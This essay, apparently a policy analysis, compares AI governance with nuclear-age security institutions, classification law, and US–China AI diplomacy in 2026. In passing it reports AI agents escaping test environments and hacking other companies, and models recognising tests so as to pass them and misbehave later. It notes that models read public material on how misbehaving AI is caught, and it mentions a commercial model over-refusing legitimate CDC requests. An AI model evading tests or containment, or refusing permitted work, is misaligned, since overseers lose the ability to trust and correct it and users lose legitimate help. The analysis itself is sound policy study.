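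The Pentagon can still easily replace a single AI company. By 10 September it had moved 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*), and Vincent expected the rest to follow within weeks (2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Hegseth had told Anthropic that other suppliers never raised such concerns. Trump's June memorandum on military and intelligence AI lets the government drop suppliers that repeatedly act against its policy (Klare, 2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*). A company that wants military contracts therefore has a reason to keep quiet about its models' weaknesses, though there is no evidence that any has done so.

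The government would find it much harder to replace the companies as a group. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) wrote that American defence institutions had little ability to use the most powerful models for many important tasks, mainly because they lacked computers and bought things too slowly. All three are connected with Los Alamos, which led the world in bomb design in 1945, but in 2025 they were asking for closer partnerships with AI companies and a large computing centre for the weapons laboratories.

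### What a government could keep secret

Physicists began keeping nuclear secrets before the government did. Around 1940 they withheld a paper showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) cites a history of classification suggesting that the German programme might have gone quite differently if its scientists had seen the paper. A country with the right science still needed uranium or plutonium.

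Advanced chips are AI's nearest equivalent to uranium, because developers need vast numbers of them to train a leading model and few companies can make them. Governments can restrict their sale, although chips are harder to detect than radioactive material. But the comparison no longer holds once training is over. The finished model is a file of numbers called weights, and running it takes far less computing power than training it did. A thief who steals the weights has the model itself, whereas one who steals a bomb's design still has to build the bomb.

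Secrecy about an AI capability might give a country a lead of months, whereas the American nuclear monopoly lasted four years. Anyone can download an open-weight model without having to steal it, and AISI found that the best ones were only months behind leading closed models at hacking. Generous and colleagues concluded that keeping people from what AI can teach them "seems impossible at the moment". Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, but Klare reports that experts soon realised other developers, including some in China, had similar capabilities or would soon have them.

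American law would also make it hard to classify AI research. The Atomic Energy Act makes nuclear weapons data secret by default, and Mark and Scher considered whether Congress could do the same for AI. A ban on publishing research would be a prior restraint, meaning a restriction on speech before it happens, and courts presume that such restraints are unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government failed to stop *The New York Times* from publishing a secret Defense Department study. To win, it would have had to show that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how to make a hydrogen bomb. It dropped the case after a newspaper published much of the information, so the Supreme Court never ruled on it.

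A 1990s dispute over encryption is closer to AI because it was about software. The State Department required a licence for an encryption program that Daniel Bernstein wrote as an academic project, since the law treated such programs as munitions. Bernstein argued that he wasn't free to teach or publish his own work, and a district court agreed that his program was a form of speech. An appeals court later distinguished code that people read from code that only instructs a machine. On this basis, Mark and Scher think the Constitution probably protects the algorithms used to train a model but not its weights. If so, the government could stop a company from releasing a model more easily than it could stop a researcher from explaining how to train one.

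The law might also affect which dangers officials talk about. Mark and Scher expect some courts to find loss of control too abstract to justify restricting a model, but to accept AI-assisted biological weapons as a justification. An official worried about both would have good reason to mention only the weapons. Since they wrote this, AI agents have escaped from test environments and hacked other companies, which would help a government argue that loss of control is real.

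Free-speech law protects researchers who want to publish, but it does not require companies to disclose their research, and much of the research on leading models takes place inside companies. Secrecy can therefore spread through trade secrets, confidentiality agreements and classified tests, without a new Atomic Energy Act. Even if no government has classified a company's safety tests, outsiders may be as unable to check them as Blackett was to check RAND's bomber study.

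### Strategists and AI researchers

Brodie and his fellow nuclear strategists didn't need to know how to build a bomb. Once physicists had told them how big the explosion would be, they could study its effects with maps and simple calculations. AI is harder for strategists to study this way because each new model has different abilities, many of which even its developers discover only through testing. A strategist's knowledge of the best model might be badly out of date within months.

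Governments therefore still depend on people who work with the models. Burnham, for example, relied on AISI's directors for his November warning. Companies know even more about their own systems. In an email to the Pentagon in January 2026, Amodei said Anthropic had based its limits on its knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". The Pentagon listened to the company but kept the authority to decide. According to the US District Court, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" at a meeting in February, then gave it three days to drop the limits.

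RAND, where the nuclear strategists worked, now has a Geopolitics of AGI Initiative. With the University of Pennsylvania, it commissioned the five papers in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. Wohlstetter would have recognised many of the questions, such as whether one country could disarm another in a surprise attack:

- James Fearon, who doubts that AI could overcome nuclear deterrence, worries more that it will help small groups to build weapons of mass destruction.
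- Karl Mueller warns that leaders might attack a rival's AI projects because they believe it is about to gain a decisive advantage, even if it isn't.
- Sarah Kreps thinks a fast, open race could be safer than a long period in which nobody knows how far the others have got.
- Miles Brundage thinks speed is the danger, because it makes companies and countries neglect safety.
- Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe doubt that ordinary arms control can work. Civilian and military AI are so similar that inspectors would have to look into a country's economic secrets as well as its military ones.

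RAND's methods and interests have lasted, but the funding for this work is different. The Air Force paid for the secret bomber study, whereas the AGI initiative publishes openly and relies on RAND's own income and on donors, including Jaan Tallinn and Open Philanthropy, who have long funded AI safety research. RAND says the donors have no influence over its findings. In this case, some of the people who worry about losing control of AI are paying for the strategists' work rather than being pushed aside by them.

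### A danger with no enemy

A bomb has no aims of its own, so most nuclear danger came from what people might do with one, and deterrence could discourage them. If an AI system escapes control, there may be nobody to deter. Generous and colleagues note that deterrence requires an adversary who can notice a threat, weigh the costs and change course, and a powerful AI system might not respond that way. Once it could copy itself and secure its own computing power, even military force might not stop it.

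Security institutions can take a danger seriously without an adversary, as they did with nuclear accidents. Nobody intended the bomber crash at Thule, and the weapons laboratories had prepared for such accidents. False alarms are a weaker example, since the mistaken signal in Wisconsin was dangerous only because the crews had an enemy to fight.

Weapons engineers also had an easier problem, because they could define an accident precisely and trust their tests. If a switch fails once in every 1,000 uses, engineers who try it 3,000 times have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. But an AI model that can recognise a test, as AISI has seen a few do, might pass every test and misbehave afterwards.

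Nuclear weapon safety is a better guide to how armed forces treat safeguards. Officers disliked coded locks on nuclear weapons because they feared the locks would fail in wartime. In the Anthropic case, Judge Gregory Katsas accepted a similar argument, citing the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. The worry has some basis, since in 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic fixed the problem. But the disputed limits on military use were contract clauses that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

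At a hearing in May, Katsas had also said that the model was "still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao had called it "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Researchers who fear loss of control say similar things about AI, but the judges saw the unpredictability as a reason to let the Pentagon reject Anthropic, which had itself warned that its models were too unreliable for autonomous weapons.

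If security institutions take on loss of control, they may try to make the research secret. Generous and colleagues want the government to study rogue AI on an isolated computer, prepare response teams and reveal less about how to detect malicious behaviour. Developers train models on public text, including discussions of how to catch a misbehaving model, and the Los Alamos paper compares this to giving an adversary one's war plans. The concern is reasonable, because a model may find it easier to evade a check it has read about. It has no real equivalent in nuclear history, because a bomb cannot learn about a safety test and evade it. But secrecy would also stop outside researchers from finding flaws in the check.

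### Are biology and cybersecurity better comparisons?

| | Nuclear weapons | Biology | Cybersecurity | AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who owns most of the technology | Governments | Universities, companies and governments | Companies | Companies |
| What it takes to make a copy | Uranium or plutonium, and factories | A sample or genetic sequence, and laboratory skill | A file | A file, and chips to run it |
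| Who pays for much of the research | Defence and energy departments | Civilian health agencies | Companies and governments | Companies |
| Harm without an attacker | Accidents | Leaks that can spread | Software failures | Systems that may resist correction |

Cybersecurity is the closest precedent for AI in ownership and secrecy. Companies run most of the computers, software is easy to copy, and outside researchers find many of the flaws. Security institutions also tried to control encryption and largely failed. After Bernstein's lawsuit, the American government relaxed its export rules on encryption, and academics went on publishing. But cybersecurity specialists usually expect a human attacker, and they can often fix a flaw by rewriting a few lines of code. Nobody writes a model's weights line by line, so there is no single line to correct if the model tends to deceive people.

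Biology is a closer precedent than nuclear technology for loss of control. A virus that escapes from a laboratory can spread without anyone wanting it to, and nobody can recall it. Good containment protects people from careless scientists as well as malicious ones. Unlike a virus, however, an AI system can read about the precautions against it. Governments also have more influence over biologists than over AI companies, because they pay for so much of the biological research. NIH could pause bird flu experiments by withholding money, but a government needs legal powers to stop an AI company, such as the export controls used in June 2026.

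Nuclear history is still the best guide to the rivalry between the United States and China, because it has produced more thinking than biology or cybersecurity has about how two powerful states can avoid attacking each other out of fear.

### What carries over

The lesson from fire and seismology, that security institutions first fund research they can use, applies best to AI because it depends on what officials need. They need to know whether a model can hack a power station more urgently than whether it might deceive its developers in a few years. But their choices affect the field less than they did in nuclear research. A physicist who wanted to study fire damage in 1955 had few sponsors outside the government, while someone who wants to study loss of control in 2026 can work for a company, find a philanthropic donor or apply to AISI.

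The lesson about secrecy also applies to AI, because a secret test can stay wrong for years whether a company or an intelligence agency hides it. It applies most strongly to the NSA's classified benchmark and less to models that anyone can download, since independent researchers can run their own tests on those models and publish the results.

Nuclear scientists lost influence to people with security clearances, but this has mostly not happened in AI so far, because governments depend on the companies' researchers. That could change if the United States started a Manhattan Project for AI, as the US-China commission proposed in 2024, or took control of a company's models under the Defense Production Act. Researchers might then need a clearance to study the most powerful models, and a scientist who disagreed with the government could lose it, as Oppenheimer did.

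## Whether a security framing helps or harms work on AI risk

People who worry about AI disagree about whether to welcome the security institutions. Supporters point to what these institutions can supply, while critics expect them to lower safety standards, make decisions in secret, or turn a danger to everyone into a contest between states. Before the AI institutes existed, the political scientist Nathan Sears tested something close to that last fear against history.

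### Resources and survival

Some AI dangers are security threats in the ordinary sense. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a June 2026 commentary from a London defence think tank, cites a case that Anthropic disclosed. In late 2025 a group backed by the Chinese state used a commercially available model to automate most of a cyber operation against about thirty targets. Dealing with such an operation seems to be a job for a government's cyber defenders.

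RUSI accepts this but worries that officials will watch the newest models and neglect ordinary defences, such as secure logins, resistance to phishing and checks on suppliers' software. Investigators could settle the point by reviewing a year of serious attacks and counting those that ordinary defences would have stopped. If these defences would have stopped most of them, money spent on screening new models might do more good elsewhere.

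Security agencies can also bring secret knowledge, secure buildings, money and authority over companies. Their knowledge is the strongest argument for a security framing, as the classifier that Anthropic developed with the NNSA shows. Authority is a weaker argument, because a government can get it in other ways. The European Union's AI Office, for example, can demand documents and evaluate general-purpose models under a published law. RUSI says companies are reluctant to give the office access because it is a regulator. If the office nevertheless obtained models before release and with their safeguards removed, as CAISI often has, that would suggest legal power matters more than a security label.

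Supporters also credit the framing with preserving government testing through changes of government. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) quotes Vice-President JD Vance's remark that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". A US institute with "safety" in its name had poor prospects under such an administration, yet it survived under a new name and kept testing. The British case adds little support for the supporters' claim, since AISI kept its original name through the 2024 election.

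The American institute's survival of a second threat, in June 2026, is harder to attribute to the security framing, because that threat came from security policy itself, when CAISI lost influence to the NSA. Anton Leicht, in *Locked Down* (2026), thinks the institute recovered because it was good at its job. Records from early 2025 showing that the Commerce Department had considered closing the institute, and why it decided not to, would be better evidence than either explanation.

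### Arms-race talk and safety thresholds

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute argue that talk of an arms race with China lowers the safety standards for military AI. They start with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on nuclear power. Starr thought engineers should estimate a technology's risks and a democratic society should decide how much risk to accept.

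For nuclear power, Starr suggested an upper limit of one death a year for every 10,000 people, roughly the risk of everyday life, and a design target of one in 100 million. In a country of 340 million, that means a limit of 34,000 deaths a year and a target of about three. Safety engineers now set similar limits for equipment. The lowest of four standard levels allows a safety system to fail up to once in every 10 times it is needed, and the highest allows no more than one failure in 10,000.

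Khlaaf and Myers West find nothing comparable for AI. Companies and safety researchers say they want to show that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", but they give no failure rate and do not define the catastrophe. They also test a model's general abilities, whereas an aviation regulator approves a particular design for particular conditions. Khlaaf and Myers West criticise both AISI and the Pentagon for this. They call the change "safety revisionism" and blame both the companies and the AI safety organisations that talk about extinction. In their view, it harms national security, because unreliable models with many security flaws would give an enemy more to attack.

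The history they cite only partly supports their argument. Starr developed his methods during an arms race, which fits their point that rivalry with another power doesn't have to lower standards. But his limits were for power stations, and military AI may be closer to nuclear weapons, whose coded locks some officers resisted.

The evidence that talk of a race with China has already lowered standards for AI consists mostly of statements by companies and politicians. Another piece of evidence is that the Pentagon followed a task force on evaluating AI models with a unit for "rapid" experiments. Much stronger evidence would be records of officials skipping a required test and citing China as the reason, or a comparison of the failure rates the Pentagon accepts for AI and for older equipment doing the same job.

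Two later developments complicate the argument. In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic wanted stricter limits on autonomous weapons than the government did, so the technologists were not asking for the lower standard. And after Khlaaf and Myers West treated loss of control as speculation, AI agents escaped from test environments and attacked real organisations. A limit on how often a targeting system may fail would not cover an agent that abandons its task and breaks into another company's computers.

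### Decisions behind closed doors

RUSI objects to a classified threshold that nobody outside can see or challenge, though it has no objection to governments examining models. Without a shared standard, each company also has to negotiate alone, and a company that the government has just labelled a supply-chain risk cannot easily refuse a "voluntary" request.

A security framing also harms other countries. The withdrawal of Fable 5 in June 2026 gave America's allies a reason to build their own models or use open ones, many of which are Chinese. Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. A policy meant to protect America's lead could therefore increase the use of models that American agencies cannot withdraw.

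Leicht expects the government to tighten control gradually. Officials will ask what happens if somebody removes a model's safeguards or steals its weights, and companies will answer that this is unlikely, or would take time. That answer won't satisfy an official who would take the blame. Leicht expects the government to then overreach, retreat after protests and keep some of the control it had taken.

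Leicht argues that no sensible developer will now release a frontier model without asking, even though the restrictions on Fable 5 lasted only 19 days and their removal looks like a full retreat. This could turn out to be wrong, and anyone could test it by listing the restrictions of 2026 and checking in a year or two which still apply, in law or in practice.

Critics also fear that security institutions will neglect harms not caused by an adversary. AISI's record supports this concern for bias but not for loss of control. The number of staff working on each subject before and after the institute was renamed would be better evidence than a list of publications.

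### Leicht's division of authority

Leicht calls his position "optimistic fatalism". He thinks tighter state control is coming and is partly justified, because the dangers are real and some private safeguards are weak. For example, anyone who can download a model can train it to ignore its safeguards. He also thinks AI will be easier to control than encryption was in the 1990s, since it depends on large data centres and enormous investment. He would therefore divide the authority that state control creates rather than try to stop that control.

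- *Within the government*, civilian agencies should keep a part in testing. Once the important facts are secret, intelligence agencies can always argue that only they know enough to decide.
- *Congress* should pass a modest law soon, even an imperfect one. Leicht favours the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Trahan and Obernolte, and fears that a law written after a disaster would give the president more power, as the PATRIOT Act did in 2001.
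- *Outside evaluators* should become so good at testing that the government has little reason to do it all in secret. After OpenAI's agents hacked other companies, two independent groups, Redwood Research and METR, took on the job of evaluating what had gone wrong.

He would also protect whistleblowers and create a body to investigate AI incidents, modelled on the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and can demand evidence but does not regulate airlines.

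This is the most practical of the proposals, and it keeps the main benefit of security ownership, which is access to secret knowledge. Its weakness is that the outside evaluators depend on companies for access to models, and RUSI found no agreement on how much access is enough. The evaluators also can't show that they are better than the NSA at a test they aren't allowed to see. The best evidence for Leicht's argument would be a case in which outsiders contradicted an agency or a company, published their reasons and still got access to the next model.

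The evidence since the summer of 2026 is mixed. The September accord gave outside auditors a role, but the companies choose them. The reported transfer of CAISSI's leaders to the White House would also concentrate authority further.

### Securing a nation and securing humanity

Leicht assumes that the state is what needs protecting and asks who should protect it. Sears asked what happens when people present the same danger as a threat to all of humanity. He finished his doctorate at the University of Toronto in early 2023 and died soon afterwards. According to a tribute, *Nathan Sears*, he had proposed a paper on superintelligence and "the Tragedy of Great Power Politics".

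His thesis compares two ways of describing a danger that could kill nearly everyone. One describes it as a risk to the nation, so the threat is another state and the remedy is to deter that state or be stronger than it. The other describes it as a risk to humanity from the technology or the damage itself, which calls for all the powers to hold back together. These remedies often conflict, because a country that builds more bombs to deter its rival adds to the danger for everyone.

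Sears studied ten attempts at macrosecuritization, the second kind of description. Four concerned nuclear weapons: international control of atomic energy, the spread of the bomb, nuclear winter and the campaign for a complete ban. The other six concerned biological weapons, the ozone hole, global warming, the "climate emergency", the loss of species and AI. He found that where such attempts failed, the great powers had not agreed to put humanity's survival first, and each had prioritized its own security. In 1946, for example, neither side in the dispute over the Baruch Plan would risk leaving the other with an advantage.

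*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the *European Journal of International Relations*, takes up the same idea and examines how states adopt an existentially dangerous technology and then get locked into it, using the atomic bomb as a cautionary example.

### Futerman's case against Aschenbrenner

In 2024 Gideon Futerman, co-author of *The Manhattan Trap*, applied Sears's findings to Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. He counted 31 uses of "national security" and six of "humanity". Of the seven uses of "existential", only one clearly referred to the danger AI poses to humanity, while three described a race with China. Word counts are crude evidence, but these are consistent with Aschenbrenner's statement that the United States "must win".

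Futerman's main objection was that such writing can help cause the race it predicts. Aschenbrenner himself held that superintelligence might need an enormous government project. No government would pay for one unless it believed the nation's survival was at stake, so persuading a government of this would bring the danger closer.

He also doubted that a country could follow Aschenbrenner's proposal to race first and slow down later. Officials would have to believe that supremacy was essential in order to win the lead, then abandon that belief in order to use the lead for safety. The Manhattan Project offers some support for this, since it continued after Germany was out of the race.

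Futerman thought an agreement might be easier now than in 1946. The United States already had the bomb then, whereas nobody has superintelligence yet and neither side can be sure of winning. He admitted he had not fully shown that such an agreement was feasible.

One reader of the essay agreed that Aschenbrenner had ignored the alternative but thought his plan was probably still better. Another asked what options remained if neither a pause nor a shared view of the danger was likely, and suggested that national-security officials might be the only people able to persuade Republicans to act. Futerman replied that a poor chance of the best outcome was no reason to choose one of the worst, and that governments could still regulate AI through ordinary politics. CAISI's later survival gives the second reader some support.

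### Can ten cases show a cause?

The sharpest objection in that discussion came from a reader, who said that nobody can prove facts about the world by definition. Sears said that macrosecuritization fails when it does not produce a response by states "sufficient to reduce or neutralize the danger", and Futerman had written that such a failure was "definitionally" dangerous. If failure already means that the danger remains, finding danger after each failure proves nothing. Futerman conceded that he had worded this badly and that the definition was slippery. Sears needed to show that national rivalry caused the failures.

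Ten cases are not many to support Sears's conclusion, and according to Futerman only three of them were detailed studies. Sears found rivalry in all the failures, but he also included successes, so he could check whether it was just as common there. Futerman counts the ozone hole, nuclear winter, biological weapons and the spread of nuclear weapons as at least partial successes.

But some of the successes have another explanation, which is that cooperation cost the great powers little.

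| Danger | What the great powers had to give up | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Atomic bomb, 1946 | The most powerful weapon in existence, or the chance to build it | No agreement |
| Spread of the bomb to more countries | Little, since they kept their own bombs | Partial success |
| Biological weapons | For the United States, a weapon its generals had never relied on much | A treaty, which the Soviet Union secretly broke |
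| Ozone hole | No weapon at all | Success |

On this reading, leaders appeal to humanity when restraint requires their country to give up little, and otherwise to the nation, so their interests determine the framing, which may itself have very little effect. The biological case fits Sears's argument especially poorly, because Matthew Meselson's warning that poorer countries would copy American germ weapons was a national-security argument, and it helped to protect everyone.

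Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, also describes the two kinds of security as often intertwined, since a state that ignores threats to civilisation cannot ensure its own survival. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, studied nuclear weapons and climate change. They trace these obstacles to the division of the world into states, which inclines leaders to treat such threats as permanent. If they are right, changing the language alone would achieve little.

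A better test would be a case in which leaders changed how they described a dangerous technology while its value to them stayed the same. If policy changed too, the description probably mattered. AI could become such a case, because superintelligence would be hugely valuable to any state, yet some officials have begun to call it a danger to everyone.

### A warning in *Qiushi*

One such warning appeared on 16 November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal. In the essay *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (roughly, "How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan added that in an intelligence explosion, a rapid burst of self-improvement, AI might develop goals that people did not expect and even threaten human survival.

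This warning resembles the scientists' statement of May 2023, but it appeared in a ruling party's own journal. It is still only a weak example of macrosecuritization, because it takes up one sentence in a long paragraph that also covers faked recordings of politicians and attacks on water and power systems, and the journal did not call for emergency measures. A follow-up on Qiushi's website, *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), called for AI to remain under human control but proposed that countries start with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief.

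Qing Yuan also complained that certain countries treat too much of AI as a security matter and restrict exports. Western critics make similar complaints, though China's also serves its interest in buying chips. China's commerce and science ministries have proposed export controls of their own on 23 AI-related technologies. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that the ministries' stated reasons include the risk that AI could escape control.

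### What Washington and Beijing agreed

The two governments were already talking, so the essay can't have started their contacts. China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that the first dialogue on AI had taken place during trade talks in the United States (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). That week, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two sides agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026)).

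China and the United States also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthrough, though some experts valued the working groups. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese government's statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), still called it AI.

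On 10 November the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue was meant to "guard against shared risks". The two countries would compare how they review advanced models before release, and either could quickly warn the other of a serious incident. Bessent was describing the danger as common to both countries, which is the first step in Sears's second description.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the *Qiushi* essay. Xi called for AI to stay under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the two leaders agreed on basic safeguards, but also that Washington had tightened its chip export limits just before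 the meeting.

The most specific result was the leaders' agreement, reported in Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), that AI should not launch major military actions by itself. In the same interview, Bessent said American companies had to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

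These contacts count against the strongest version of Sears's argument, that a government which treats AI as a national contest will not cooperate over a shared danger. The American government treated AI as a contest and cooperated with its rival in the same month. The contacts fit the weaker version well, because neither country has accepted a limit on how capable its models may become. They also fit the rival explanation, since talks and a hotline require either side to give up very little.

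Secrecy may limit even this much cooperation. Bessent wants to compare how the two countries review models, but the American benchmark for covered frontier models is classified, so his officials could describe the procedure but not show the test. Using the incident channel would be harder. The first time a powerful model escapes, the government responsible would have to tell its main rival about a weakness that its own security agencies might want to keep secret.
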